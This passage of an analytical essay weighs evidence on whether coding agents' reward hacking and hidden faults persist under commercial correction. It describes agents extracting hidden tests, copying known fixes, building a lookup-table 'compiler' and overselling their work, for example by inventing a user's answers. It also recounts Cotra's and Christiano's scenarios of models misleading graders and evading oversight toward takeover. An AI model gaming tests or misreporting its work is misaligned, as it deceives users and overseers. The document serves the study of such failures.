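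Poor information may explain some of the differences too. iAfrica notes that most public data on model safety comes from developers' own tests, which makes it hard for buyers to compare products. Zico Kolter, a co-founder of Gray Swan, hopes the tracker will start a "race to the top". If it does, customers will be able to punish gaming, which they mostly couldn't do before. The score will also become a proxy. Keeping the scenarios private prevents developers from training on the exact cases, but they can still write similar ones and train on those.

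Gray Swan says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls the findings, but it has related commercial interests. As an AI safety business, it gains if buyers start to care about such scores, and it developed 12 of the tracker's 17 tests with Nvidia, whose models it rates. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* lists areas such as cybersecurity, data protection and bias for these tests, while Gray Swan files reward hacking under loss of control, so Nvidia may have had no part in the reward hacking test. The results show no obvious favouritism towards Nvidia. Its models were among the worst for reward hacking, and one had the worst score for resisting malicious instructions hidden in material an agent reads.

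### Gaming in newer models

Two of METR's findings from 2026 make a steady decline hard to believe. One is the record cheating rate that Rogero mentions, which METR (2026) detected in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method the task forbids. In one case the model's intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests, and in another the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

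METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended heavily on how it scored the cheating. Counting cheating as failure gave about 11.3 hours, while counting it as success gave over 270 hours, far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. Discarding the runs with cheating gave 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 hours to more than a year. METR considers none of these figures robust. OpenAI had the right to review the post before publication, but METR says it changed none of its conclusions as a result.

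The other finding concerns Claude Opus 4.6, whose predecessor had a 0% gaming rate on Thaman's standard tasks. According to Rogero, METR found that Opus 4.6 tried to game an early version of MirrorCode in about 80% of its attempts, using elaborate methods to get at the material the testing software used for grading. This suggests that a 0% rate on one test does not guarantee a low rate on another, though the percentages come from different models and different tests and so do not show that gaming rose.

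In its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September, OpenAI calls the model better aligned than GPT-5.6 Sol and credits changes ranging from the choice of pretraining data to the grading of attempts in reinforcement learning. The GPT-6.2 models' low rates in Gray Swan's test fit this claim but can't confirm it, because METR used different tasks.

Cursor found that one kind of gaming increased from one model to the next. In *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, Jain reports that Cursor used an auditing agent to read 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at SWE-bench Pro. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, the model had retrieved the known fix instead of working it out. The model usually found the accepted pull request or the corrected file on the public web. Sometimes it searched the history bundled with the project for the later change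 that fixed the bug.

Cursor then removed the history, blocked most of the internet and ran the models again. On a related benchmark, SWE-bench Multilingual, the scores at the highest effort setting listed for each model were:

| Model | Open access | Restricted access | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.33% | 76.06% | 0.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 84.80% | 80.47% | 4.3 |
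| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.16% | 82.03% | 9.1 |
| GPT-5.4 | 79.00% | 75.20% | 3.8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 77.80% | 74.40% | 3.4 |
| Composer 2.5 (Cursor's own) | 79.15% | 71.60% | 7.5 |

Anthropic's models gained almost 15 points from Opus 4.6 to Opus 4.8 with open access, and 6 with restricted access. The newer models were better, but most of the apparent improvement depended on access to the web and the project's history. OpenAI's models showed no such growth, so the trend doesn't always accompany greater capability. Jain also notes that the size of the differences depends on the prompts, and that attempts to cheat increased when Cursor told agents to keep working without stopping.

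On SWE-bench Pro, restricting access reduced Opus 4.8's score from 87.1% to 73.0%, a smaller drop than the audit might suggest. If 63% of the original successes came from looking up the fix, those successes made up about 55 points of the score, but the restrictions lowered it by only 14. The model could apparently have solved roughly three-quarters of those tasks without looking up the fix.

Retrieving an existing fix spoils the benchmark as a measure of skill, but a customer with a bug in a real project would be pleased if the agent found that another programmer had already fixed it. The agent's developer may lose no business over retrieval, so it has little commercial reason to remove it. Cursor has a different motive, since it needs to know how good its own model is. That model, Composer 2.5, had the largest drop on SWE-bench Pro in the study, almost 21 points, and Cursor says it does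 not treat the model's standard score as reliable.

An experiment at Anthropic tested more directly whether a remedy can leave the side effects of gaming in place. The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* reports that researchers gave a model hints about how to cheat and then trained it on real programming tasks. The model learned to cheat, and it also began to deceive people and sabotage work in other situations. Anthropic then applied a standard remedy, training the model on human judgements of its answers. Afterwards the model behaved well in conversation but not in programming, so a company that checked only the conversations would have thought the problem was solved.

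Inoculation prompting, which permits cheating during training, worked much better against the deception and sabotage, while prompts that strictly forbade cheating made both worse. The Decoder reports that Anthropic already uses inoculation prompting. The technique separates cheating from the worse behaviour, so a developer who wants an agent that doesn't cheat still has to deal with the cheating.

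Lower average rates are also weak evidence about the worst cases. The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face involved models from OpenAI, whose later releases had the lowest rates in Gray Swan's test. In September OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests (Reuters, *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, 2026). Holding back a product means losing sales, so at least one developer will accept some loss to avoid visible misbehaviour. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI was mainly worried about customers, regulators or the behaviour itself.

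### Whether a deliberate fix refutes a claim about defaults

If gaming fell almost to zero everywhere, that might or might not refute the claim that proxy-trained systems fail by default, depending on how it happened. Three sources describe people working on the problem directly. NIST, the American standards agency, writes that developers using reinforcement learning "must carefully design training tasks" if they want to prevent reward hacking. Leike describes specially made training data. The Qwen Team had to keep adding new patterns to its monitor as agents found new tricks.

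The weak version of the thesis predicts this, since it exempts faults that someone works on specifically. It would be evidence against that version if gaming had disappeared while developers rewarded only test results. More capable models gamed less in SpecBench, which could be weak evidence of that, but their developers had also changed the training.

The middle version predicts that visible failures will decline too, and for the strong version, how often they occur matters less than how severe they are. A lasting decline would refute the claim that visible gaming survives everything developers normally do about it. Some people may have meant this claim when they cited coding agents as a warning, and it already looks wrong for Anthropic's models on Thaman's standard tasks.

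People who trust the market can reasonably reply that a product can fail by default without its customers noticing. Milk goes bad by default, but refrigeration is so cheap and common that shoppers seldom find sour milk and don't think of milk as a product that fails. If every developer routinely removed gaming before release, a warning that systems fail by default would be true but of little practical interest, because it would describe a stage of production that customers never see.

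Coding agents haven't reached that point. A customer who chose Grok 4.7 or Gemini 3.8 Flash got an agent that cheated in most of Gray Swan's runs. All 13 models Thaman tested gamed more on harder tasks, so developers may have to repeat the work of reducing gaming as they give agents harder jobs. Refrigeration, by contrast, works equally well on every bottle. Thaman expects hardened environments to bring diminishing returns unless evaluators keep improving them. Leike is far more optimistic, but he also writes that knowing how to solve the problem is not enough and that developers have to keep doing the work. He thinks the work is still in "easy mode" because people can read and understand what today's models produce.

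### Shortfalls that customers tolerate

METR's maintainers objected mostly to omissions, which market pressure corrects less effectively. A user gets angry the same day an agent deletes a test file, but a second copy of an existing function causes no trouble until somebody changes one copy and forgets the other, perhaps a year later. The person who then has to find the mistake may not have chosen the agent and may not know which model wrote the code.

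Many customers, such as small businesses that commission websites, may never look at the code they receive. Even the Qwen Team's engineers, who do read code, complained mostly about other things.

Remedies for gaming don't help much with code that passes tests but can't be merged. Moving the grader's files out of reach prevents an agent from copying the answers, and a monitor can penalise it for downloading a fix, but neither gives it any reason to follow a project's naming rules.

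The two Claude models that appear in both studies illustrate the difference. Claude 3.7 Sonnet gamed some of Thaman's standard tasks, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 gamed none. In METR's blind review, the later model's time horizon was roughly 19 minutes longer when judged by the tests, but only about two minutes longer when judged by the maintainers' standard. The maintainers found better code quality in Sonnet 4.5 than in Claude Opus 4, so Anthropic had not neglected quality entirely. The lag in reliability that Kapoor and Narayanan want developers to measure may have a similar cause, since a buyer can compare success rates in an afternoon but needs months of working with an agent to learn how dependable it is.

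Companies have started to respond where poor code causes problems for their customers. Cosine's penalty for messy patches and Cognition's FrontierCode benchmark are two examples. Both companies' customers include professional software teams, who have to work with the code afterwards. How far this spreads probably depends on who buys coding agents. A bank that will maintain its payment system for 20 years has much more reason to ask for readable code than an agency paid per finished app.

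## Failures that pass both the tests and the review

METR's maintainers could reject a patch only for problems they noticed. If an agent had given them submission D, the tidy median function that mishandles missing readings, they would probably have accepted it, and METR would have counted it as a success. An agent that wrote only code like D would have scored about as well as the human programmers in that study. Research on everyday use can miss these failures too. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions from 1,639 repositories but counted a failure only when the developer objected to it.

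### When somebody notices

Faults in code come to light at different times, and the timing largely decides who pays for them.

| When somebody notices | Example | Who pays |
|---|---|---|
| When the tests run | A fix breaks an existing feature | Almost nobody, since the agent tries again |
| At review | Submission B has no documentation | The reviewer, in time |
| After merging | Two copies of a function drift apart | Whoever maintains the program, or its users |
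| Never | Submission D returns a wrong median | Nobody who could trace the loss to the code |

A failure that somebody notices only after the code is merged still costs money. A programmer spends a day finding the bug, or a customer asks for a refund. These costs usually come late, so they put less commercial pressure on the agent's developer than an immediate complaint would.

An undetected failure can still do harm. If a greenhouse sets its heating by D's medians, some of the plants may die, but the owner will blame the weather. The agent's developer gets no complaint, so they don't know there is a fault to correct.

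Calling a failure "never detected" can only mean that nobody has detected it yet. The behaviour of Python's own median function would have counted as an undetected failure until a user reported it. Researchers who want to count such failures therefore have to look harder than ordinary users and reviewers do, by writing extra tests, rerunning merged code or reading the agents' logs.

### Hidden tests that combine features

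*SpecBench* has agents write 30 programs from scratch. The smallest, a parser for a common data format, is about 1,500 lines long in the reference version, and the largest, an operating-system kernel, is about 110,000. The agent can see and run one set of tests, which check each feature separately. A second, hidden set tests features in combination but requires nothing beyond the written specification. For a database, the visible tests separately check joining two tables, grouping rows and filtering the groups. A hidden test does all three in one query. The benchmark's main measure is the pass rate on the visible tests minus the pass rate on the hidden ones.

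The agents passed nearly all the visible tests, but their results on the hidden tests varied widely. For Claude Code, the gap between visible and hidden results was 43 to 48 points, depending on how the researchers organised its repeated attempts. According to the benchmark's summary, the gap grows by 28 points for every tenfold increase in code size. In the detailed results, the increase is about 27 points and applies to the 90th percentile, the gap that only the worst tenth of runs exceed, not to the typical run. Program size explains only about a fifth of the variation. The largest gap was 21 points among programs under 10,000 lines and 100 points among those over 25,000.

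One of the worst runs involved a C compiler. OpenAI's Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler, stored their outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the run, Codex had written a real 7,900-line compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the attempts chose the table because it scored higher on the visible tests. This is submission C on a larger scale, and anyone who opened the file would have rejected it.

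Such deliberate exploits were rare. More often, the agent wrote each feature separately and the features didn't work together. One database passed every visible test but only 35% of the hidden ones, because the code that grouped rows could not find the columns that a join had added. The database task has only 11 hidden tests, so each is worth about nine percentage points. This failure is closer to an omission, and *SpecBench* accepts that it was not a deliberate hack, but still calls the whole gap between visible and hidden test scores reward hacking.

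Nobody reviewed these programs, and a maintainer might have caught many of their faults. Another case in *SpecBench* is closer to submission D. Claude Opus 4.6 had written a 186,000-line C compiler under continuous human supervision, and the compiler passed a well-known suite of more than 900 test programs. On the benchmark's compiler task, it passed 97.8% of the visible tests and 83.3% of the 299 hidden ones. Nearly all of the roughly 50 hidden-test failures were among the 61 tests that give the compiler an invalid program and expect an error message. For example, it accepted a program that passes three numbers to a function that takes two. The suite used to guide its development checked only that valid programs ran correctly. The compiler passed more than 97% of the tests on valid programs that combined several features, so the work was competent except that it missed the requirement to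 reject invalid programs.

*SpecBench* doesn't compare the models with human programmers. The reference programs pass both sets of tests, so the tasks are possible, but a person who had only the visible tests might also get the combinations wrong. More capable models had smaller gaps, which is some evidence against the idea that hidden faults grow with capability. Developers may offset this improvement by giving stronger models longer programs to write.

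Improving the visible tests helped only sometimes. When agents could see some tests that combined features, the average gap on the database task fell from 35 points to 9, but the gap on the C compiler widened by 25 points.

### Programs that agents keep extending

Some faults matter only when somebody has to change the program. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) had agents write a program and then extend it over several rounds, for a total of 196 rounds across 36 problems. In one problem, the first round asks for a tool that searches Python files. The second adds two more programming languages, and the fifth adds another three. An agent that hard-coded Python into every part of its first version has to add the other languages to that code. It sees no tests and keeps no memory of earlier conversations, so it has to work from the code alone.

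They measured verbosity as the share of lines that either duplicate other code or match one of 137 patterns of wasteful code. Their other measure, erosion, shows how much of a program's complexity sits in functions that are already too complicated. Each function gets a mass:

mass = C × √L

Here C is the number of independent paths through the function and L is its number of lines. Erosion is the share of the program's total mass that is in functions with C above 10. Suppose a program has one function with 12 paths and 100 lines, and two functions with 4 paths and 25 lines each. The masses are 120, 20 and 20, so erosion is 120/160, or 0.75.

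Erosion rose during 77% of the agents' runs and verbosity during 75.5%. In one program by Claude Opus 4.7, the main function grew from 38 lines to 240 in eight rounds. It handled seven command-line options with seven nearly identical pairs of branches, where a programmer would normally have written one helper function.

For comparison, Orlanski and colleagues measured 473 human Python repositories, from hobby projects to major frameworks:

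| Code | Verbosity | Erosion |
|---|---|---|
| Human repositories | 0.19 | 0.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.43 | 0.70 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.48 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5.2 Codex | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.32 | 0.49 |
| GPT-5.5, told to avoid bloated code | 0.21 | 0.21 |

The agents' ordinary code was clearly worse on both measures. The comparison is slightly unfair to the agents on verbosity, because some of the 137 patterns came from faults that people had observed in agents' code. But the growth in verbosity came almost entirely from duplication, which doesn't depend on those patterns. Human projects also decay, but less often, with erosion rising in 53% of them. Orlanski and colleagues add that agents' code gets worse five to seven times as fast per step. That claim is weaker, because a step for an agent is a new set of requirements, while a step for a human project is the interval between two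 commits sampled from its history.

OpenAI's newer models wrote much cleaner code than its older ones, while Anthropic's got slightly worse. When given instructions that listed the patterns to avoid, GPT-5.5 came close to the human average on verbosity and beat it on erosion, but it passed every test in 9.2% of rounds, down from 14.8%. Only GPT-5.4's code improved from start to finish under these instructions.

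That 14.8% was the best result of any model, so most of the code in this benchmark had not passed its tests, and no maintainer reviewed it. The benchmark is useful here because it shows a cost that a single round of testing would miss. The average price of a round more than doubled between the first and the last, although later rounds may simply have been harder.

### What happens to merged code

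*Beyond Bug Fixes* (Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy, 2026) ran an automatic code checker on Python projects before and after 1,210 bug fixes that agents wrote and maintainers merged. By its count, 190 of the fixes, or about 16%, introduced at least one new problem. Most of the problems concerned maintainability, such as repeated text or functions with too many branches. The checker also reported 48 bugs, 41 of them in its most serious class. In 23 cases the code called a function with the wrong number of arguments, which normally crashes a Python program as soon as that line runs. If the checker was right, no test had ever run those lines. The study did not compare the agents with human programmers, who may introduce problems just as often.

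Performance fixes are easier to check because the claimed improvement can be measured. In one example in *Merged, Not Measured*, the agent Devin reported that it had cut a scheduling calculation from about six seconds to 70 milliseconds. One maintainer suggested a stricter time limit for the new test, another approved the change, and the first merged it 1.1 hours after it was submitted. Neither maintainer reported repeating the measurement.

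The researchers then ran 30 merged performance fixes themselves. Eighteen delivered the improvement the agent had claimed, three delivered a smaller speedup, and nine brought no significant gain or made things worse. With a sample this small, the true share of fixes that bring no significant gain could be from about 17% to 48%. All 30 had changed a test, which only 37% of agents' performance fixes do, so the sample probably overrepresents careful work.

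Fourteen of the 30 also changed the program's behavior on inputs the tests did not cover. Some of those changes may be harmless or even welcome, but they are the best candidates in any of these studies for failures like D, because the code had passed its tests and a maintainer had accepted it.

People's attempts to speed up code also go wrong unnoticed. *Merged, Not Measured* cites a study of 98 human optimisations in JavaScript, 16% of which slowed the program down on at least one JavaScript engine. Another study found that 19.6% of commits to the data-processing system Hadoop made something significantly slower. These studies show that the problem is old, but neither used the same procedure as the re-runs, so they can't show whether agents have made it worse.

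A third approach is to track how soon merged code is changed. Published results conflict. Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026), in *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, describe one study that found human-written lines lasted longer than those of every agent, another that found no significant difference, and a third that found some agents' code needed fewer changes than human code. To find out why, they analysed 854,139 lines from 2,802 merged pull requests in 215 repositories in 88 ways.

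Small decisions about how to count and classify code changed the results substantially. Programmers often copy a whole outside library into a project. Such copies and other machine-generated files made up 34.1% of the human lines but less than 4% of the agents' lines. A later update replaces them all at once, so the share of human lines that somebody later modified is 50.3% with these files included and 30.1% without them. In their earlier study, the researchers had sorted changes by keywords, and a rule that looked for "auth" (for authentication) could also match the "Co-authored-by" line that agents add to their commits. That error made agents' code appear to need far more preventive work than it did.

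Code from agents that a developer supervises, mainly GitHub's Copilot, lasted longer than human code under almost every choice of analysis. In the earlier study's main analysis, an agent's line that nobody had yet changed was about 24% less likely to change at any given moment than a human line in the same repository. For Devin, which works with less supervision, the result depended on the method. When every line was treated as independent, 15 of 22 analyses comparing code across repositories found that people changed Devin's code sooner than human code. Only three found this after accounting for how lines in the same repository tend to change together, and randomly shuffled labels produced as many such results. No analysis within repositories found a difference.

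These results refute the simple claim that agents' code is disposable, but they are weaker evidence about whether it is correct. A line can survive because it works, because nobody uses it, or because nobody has noticed that it is wrong, so even Submission D's code would have a high survival rate.

Repairs are better evidence of delayed failure than changes in general. Rahman and colleagues cite a comparison within 218 repositories, where the odds of needing a verified fix within 30 days were 62% higher for agents' pull requests than for people's. A second study found about 49% more corrective changes to agents' code than to human code, although agents' code was changed no sooner overall. But when Rahman and colleagues applied five published study designs to their own data, changing a single choice in each design was enough to alter its result. The finding about corrective changes depended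 on how the researchers classified the changes. Agents' code may well need more repairs than human code, but the size of the difference is uncertain.

### Reverts at a company that doubled its output

If agents were filling projects with serious delayed failures, companies that rely on them should be undoing more and more changes. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) studied a company that had told its developers to double their output. Agents came to write about 90% of its pull requests, and the total rose to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, while the number of people reviewing code grew only by half. The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share reviewed by another AI system rose from about 19% to 84%.

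The rate of reverts, changes that undo an earlier change, nevertheless stayed stable. By one estimate, each developer produced 1.8 times as many pull requests as before and 1.4 times as many reverts, so reverts per pull request fell by about a fifth. This is good evidence against a surge in failures bad enough to prompt a revert. The evidence also comes from comparing the same company before and after, which few of the other studies can do.

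Reverts miss many faults, however. A team that finds a bug may fix it with a new change instead, and agents have made that easier. A revert also requires somebody to notice the fault, and fewer people were looking. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* itself calls merge and revert rates coarse proxies for quality.

Review has become thinner elsewhere too. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracked 224 organisations, including prominent AI developers. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no trace of AI, a share that hardly changed from early 2024. The typical share for AI-assisted ones was about eight points lower. But by June 2026, review comments per thousand lines had fallen to 36% of their early-2024 rate for AI-assisted changes and 46% for the rest. Some of the decline may reflect cleaner code or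 longer changes that need little discussion. If it mostly reflects haste, more faults are getting past review in human code as well, and a comparison between human and agent code will not reveal the increase.

### Tests that Claude wrote

Good tests are the main protection against delayed failures in which a later change breaks something that used to work. METR's 2025 review found that all four passing patches by Claude 3.7 Sonnet lacked adequate tests. *The Quality of Claude AI-authored Python Tests Is Not Weaker Than Human-authored* (Leith, 2026) reports much better results for newer models. It compares tests from Extractor, a tool that Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote from scratch over several weeks, with tests from Django and Pandas, two large, long-established human projects. In 78% of the episodes in which Claude wrote or edited tests, nobody had asked it to.

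Leith undid the code change that each test came with and checked whether the test then failed, as it should. He also planted small faults in the code, such as replacing "less than" with "less than or equal to", and counted how many each test caught.

| Measure | Extractor (Claude) | Django (human) | Pandas (human) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests that failed when Leith undid the change | 96.6% | 97.7% | 95.4% |
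| Artificial faults caught, in the changed lines | 53.2% | 48.0% | 45.0% |
| Artificial faults caught, anywhere the test runs | 46.3% | 50.0% | 45.7% |

Leith also measured whole test suites. Extractor's suite caught 58.8% of the artificial faults, and the suite for a similar-sized part of Django caught 58.3%. About four in ten faults therefore got past every test for that part of Django, a respected human project. Some of those faults may make no practical difference, but agents' code is clearly not the only code that can pass its tests while containing a fault.

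The main comparison covers only one program by Claude, though Leith extends it to two others that contain tests by both people and AI. The tests also share their author's misunderstandings. An agent that didn't handle missing temperature readings in submission D would probably leave them out of D's tests too. Those tests could score perfectly on Leith's first measure without ever checking a list with a missing reading, because they would still fail if somebody removed the function. He measures how well tests protect what the code already does, not whether the code does what people wanted.

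### What agents report about their own work

A user who cannot read all the code depends on what the agent says about it. In August 2026 Transluce published *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, the study of real sessions that Rogero cites. The study defines overselling as leaving the user with a better impression of the work than the evidence available to the agent supports. An agent oversells if it reports that all tests pass when it never ran them, or if it leaves an error message out of its summary.

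In one session, the agent was supposed to interview the user about a plan and record the answers for other agents to follow. The tool for asking questions was broken and returned empty answers to all sixteen questions. The agent invented a choice for each one and committed the list to the project as the user's decisions. The user then asked where the answers had come from. In a milder case, the agent fixed the cause of a missing link on a web page and listed the link as "verified working", although the page was behind a login and the agent had never seen the page.

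Transluce had Claude Opus 5 judge about 8,600 sessions against a written definition and used a second model to challenge every verdict of severe misconduct. Overselling counted as severe if it was flagrant or had serious consequences, such as putting untested code into production. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from a public collection (about 86), but only 0.1% of 3,627 sessions by Transluce's own staff (about four). The two groups may have used different models, set different tasks or supervised their agents differently, so neither figure is a general rate. Nobody scored human programmers' progress reports in the same way, and programmers also sometimes report unfinished work as finished.

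When an agent oversells its work, a failing test that the user would have dealt with that evening can become a bug that customers find next month. But the session's log usually contains evidence of the overselling, and an automatic reader can find it by comparing the agent's claims with what it did. Submission D leaves no such evidence if the agent believes its code is correct. Transluce found false claims easier to catch than misleading omissions, and it chose not to measure laziness because it could rarely prove that an agent had neglected something.

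### Looking right and being right

These studies do not follow a model through training, so they can't show whether training taught it to produce work that merely looks right. An older paper, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen et al., 2024), compared models' work before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the reward reflects what human judges approve of. People with only a few minutes per answer judged the work. After training, the models' answers were more convincing but no more likely to be correct. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by about 24 percentage points on questions about a long text and by about 18 points on programming problems.

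The models Wen and colleagues studied were small by current standards, and a maintainer can take longer than the few minutes their evaluators had. The larger difference is that their training rewarded evaluators' approval, which a wrong but plausible answer can win, whereas a model trained only on tests gets no reward for making its code appeal to a reader. METR's maintainers refused many verbose and untidy patches, which suggests that training had done little to make the code appeal to reviewers.

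Later work does show optimisation favouring code that passes the tests without being correct. The Qwen Team's unmonitored model passed more tests in total while solving fewer tasks legitimately. In *SpecBench*, choosing among attempts by their visible score replaced a working compiler with a lookup table, even though no training took place during the runs. Neither result explains a fault like D's. The supervised C compiler accepted invalid programs because its tests never included any, and an honest programmer with the same tests could have made the same mistake.

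Training models to please reviewers could change this. If a developer responds to refused patches by rewarding whatever reviewers approve, it will be training its model much as Wen and colleagues trained theirs. To check for the effect, a developer could train one copy of a model on tests alone and another on tests and reviewers' approval, then run hidden tests on the patches that reviewers accept from each. If the second copy's accepted patches fail more often, the training has made faults harder for reviewers to see. If not, the developer has gained more readable code without making faults harder to see.

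## What visible failures reveal about hidden ones

Nobody knows how often people merge code like submission D, so both readings of the coding evidence depend on inferring hidden failures from visible ones. On the first reading, the faults maintainers find are a sign of others they miss. The second reading relies on how quickly developers correct the faults people complain about, which is reassuring about hidden faults only if correcting the visible ones also reduces the hidden ones.

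### What a correction changes

Suppose a company learns that its agent writes lookup tables like submission C, and trains it to stop. The training might make the agent more likely to do what people want in general, in which case it would also give up tricks that nobody has caught yet. Or it might only stop the agent from writing lookup tables and leave the rest of its behavior unchanged.

Customers would stop complaining about lookup tables whether the correction was broad or narrow, so the fall in gaming rates among some companies' models fits both accounts. Telling them apart requires counting failures that the correction didn't target. A developer could train an agent not to write lookup tables, then measure how often it uses a trick that the training didn't cover, such as a value that counts as equal to anything. If that trick becomes rarer too, the correction was at least partly broad.

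Even a broad correction of cheating might not reach submission D, whose fault was an oversight.

### A calculation with invented numbers

A short calculation shows how much each kind of evidence can contribute. All its probabilities are invented. The question is whether agents will go on producing hidden failures in numbers that matter, despite ordinary commercial effort, as the middle version claims. Someone starts out thinking this as likely as not, which means odds of 1 to 1. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, multiplies the odds at each observation by

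P(observation if hidden failures persist) / P(observation if they do not).

| Observation | Probability if hidden failures persist | Probability if they do not | Chance that they persist, after the observation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | | | 50% |
| Maintainers refuse much test-passing code | 0.9 | 0.8 | 53% |
| Visible gaming fell after complaints | 0.8 | 0.9 | 50% |
| Failures that nobody had trained against also fell | 0.2 | 0.7 | 22% |

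The gap between test results and merge decisions barely changes the odds, because tests leave out so much that we should expect a gap either way. The fall in visible gaming also barely changes them, though it is slightly more probable if correction is broad, since a company whose fixes don't carry over has to fix each exploit separately. With these numbers, the two effects cancel exactly. Only the last observation changes the odds substantially, because the two accounts predict different results.

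Other inputs give other answers:

| Change to the inputs | Chance that hidden failures persist, after all three observations |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Start at 20% instead of 50% | 7% |
| Start at 80% | 53% |
| Merge gap much less likely if hidden failures do not persist (0.9 against 0.3) | 43% |
| Fall in untargeted failures more likely even if hidden failures persist (0.5 against 0.7) | 42% |
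| Fall in untargeted failures equally likely either way (0.7 against 0.7) | 50% |
| Researchers look for a fall in untargeted failures and find none (0.8 against 0.3) | 73% |

Two people who start out 20% and 80% confident in the thesis can agree about all the evidence and still end up far apart. Treating the merge gap as stronger evidence requires believing that developers who could remove hidden failures would also have closed the gap. That is hard to defend when so many refusals to merge were about conventions nobody had told the agents to follow.

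The calculation also treats the three observations as independent once we know whether hidden failures persist. But one change in training might improve a model's results on several benchmarks at once, in which case those results should count as roughly one observation.

### Cotra's argument that patches leave the problem in place

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI* (2022) gives one reason to doubt broad correction. The essay is about systems much more capable than today's coding agents. In its scenario, a fictional company trains a model on a wide range of tasks, with rewards from human judgements and automatic scores. The company builds the most powerful model it can and takes only basic precautions. Cotra doesn't claim that real companies will behave this way. She uses these assumptions to work out what would happen without special effort,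 and concludes that under them an AI takeover is more likely than not.

Magma corrects failures much as companies do now. When its researchers notice that Alex sometimes deceives people, they add training examples that penalize deception, retrain the model and test it on new opportunities to deceive. Cotra expects this to work on everything the researchers can understand and test for, and to mostly eliminate failures such as prejudiced speech and deleting an entire codebase.

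She worries about what Alex learns from the process. If Alex understands how its training works, the best way to earn reward is to do whatever will look good to the people and programs that grade it. Magma's corrections then "change the nature of the game", in her words, but Alex still tries to look good to its graders. If Magma hires more careful graders, the best strategy becomes misleading those graders. If Magma sets traps, the best strategy becomes working out which situations are traps. And if Magma catches Alex in an early attempt to take control and penalises it, Alex may learn to wait for a better opportunity.

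Cotra's argument depends on her claim that a model that aims for reward will score higher than an honest one as long as training contains even a few situations where deception is rewarded and the model can recognise them. If Magma removed every such situation, the two would score the same, so the reward still wouldn't favour the honest model. She is unconvinced by arguments that training would favour honesty anyway because it is simpler or more natural. Someone who does find those arguments convincing has good reason to expect broad correction.

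Cotra also saw that this dispute would be hard to settle with evidence. She writes that people who worry about takeover cite gaming as a warning, while people who aren't worried point out that developers corrected it easily. Even if improvements carried over from one safety test to the next, that would fit both views, because a model clever enough to anticipate tests would pass the new ones too. In the calculation, this means raising the 0.2 to about 0.7, which leaves the chance at 50%.

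That objection applies only to models that can recognise tests and have some reason to behave differently elsewhere. It has little bearing on submission D. A model that overlooks missing readings isn't concealing anything. If such mistakes become rarer on tests its developers did not train for, they are probably rarer in ordinary use too.

### Christiano's story about better and better sensors

In Christiano's 2021 *Another (outer) alignment failure story*, AI systems keep trying to make things look good to people, as they learned to do in training. The story does not depend on a model waiting for a chance to misbehave.

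At first the systems fail in visible ways. A financial adviser puts a client's money into a Ponzi scheme because the balance looks good until the client tries to withdraw it. A factory colludes with its auditors to report revenue it never earned. In a war game, drones let the enemy take a city but corrupt the messages coming out of it so everything seems fine. People correct each failure by improving the measure. They penalise the adviser when somebody later discovers a fraud, judge the factory by its corrected accounts, and check on the city by satellite. Then they audit the auditors and add sensors to detect interference with other sensors.

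For a long time this works, and people are healthier and richer as a result. But machines gradually take over auditing and sensor design until, as in *What failure looks like*, people can no longer follow what is going on. People end up with an enormous system for ensuring that nobody ever reports a problem. Once they can't check the sensors themselves, a lack of reports no longer means that little is wrong, because the machines may simply have learned to prevent reports. The sensors eventually fail without leaving a trace in any record.

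Christiano cautions that in his story alignment is harder, society handles AI more competently, and the outcome is worse than he expects, and he puts it at perhaps the 10th to 20th percentile on each. The story centres on a world that changes completely in about three years. He thinks a much slower change would be significantly less frightening because people would have time to solve the problems. He also leaves out the large amount of safety research that AI systems would be helping with by then.

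Christiano's story is therefore compatible with much of what people who trust the market say about coding agents. Commercial pressure could keep correcting failures for years, including some that were hidden at first, before anything like his ending became possible. This correction depends on whether people can still check the work, and with code they usually can if somebody takes the time to read it.

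### Corrections that improve the audit

Developers who find an exploit often change the environment as well as the model. *Maco-RL* (2026), a report on training agents with a mixture of tasks, describes models that retrieved the human fix from a project's history or took the missing function from a spare copy elsewhere on the machine. The developers deleted the revealing history and the spare copies, and restored the protected test files so that an agent's edits to them could not affect its final score. These narrow corrections removed the leaks that people had identified, but did not require the model to become less inclined to look for others.

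*MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes a more ambitious approach, in which a separate "hack agent" searched the practice environments before training for ways to earn the reward without doing the task. It found many exploits that had never appeared in training and that existing clean-up procedures did not cover. The developers closed these exploits and ran the hack agent again, repeating both steps until it could not find a successful exploit in any environment.

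This is a good reply to the claim that correction removes only what people have noticed. A company embarrassed by one exploit has a reason to look for others, and a search can reveal a hidden failure before any customer encounters it. But a more capable model might find an exploit that the hack agent could not. The hack agent also looks for ways to get credit without doing the work, so its search wouldn't cover an honest solution that mishandles missing readings.

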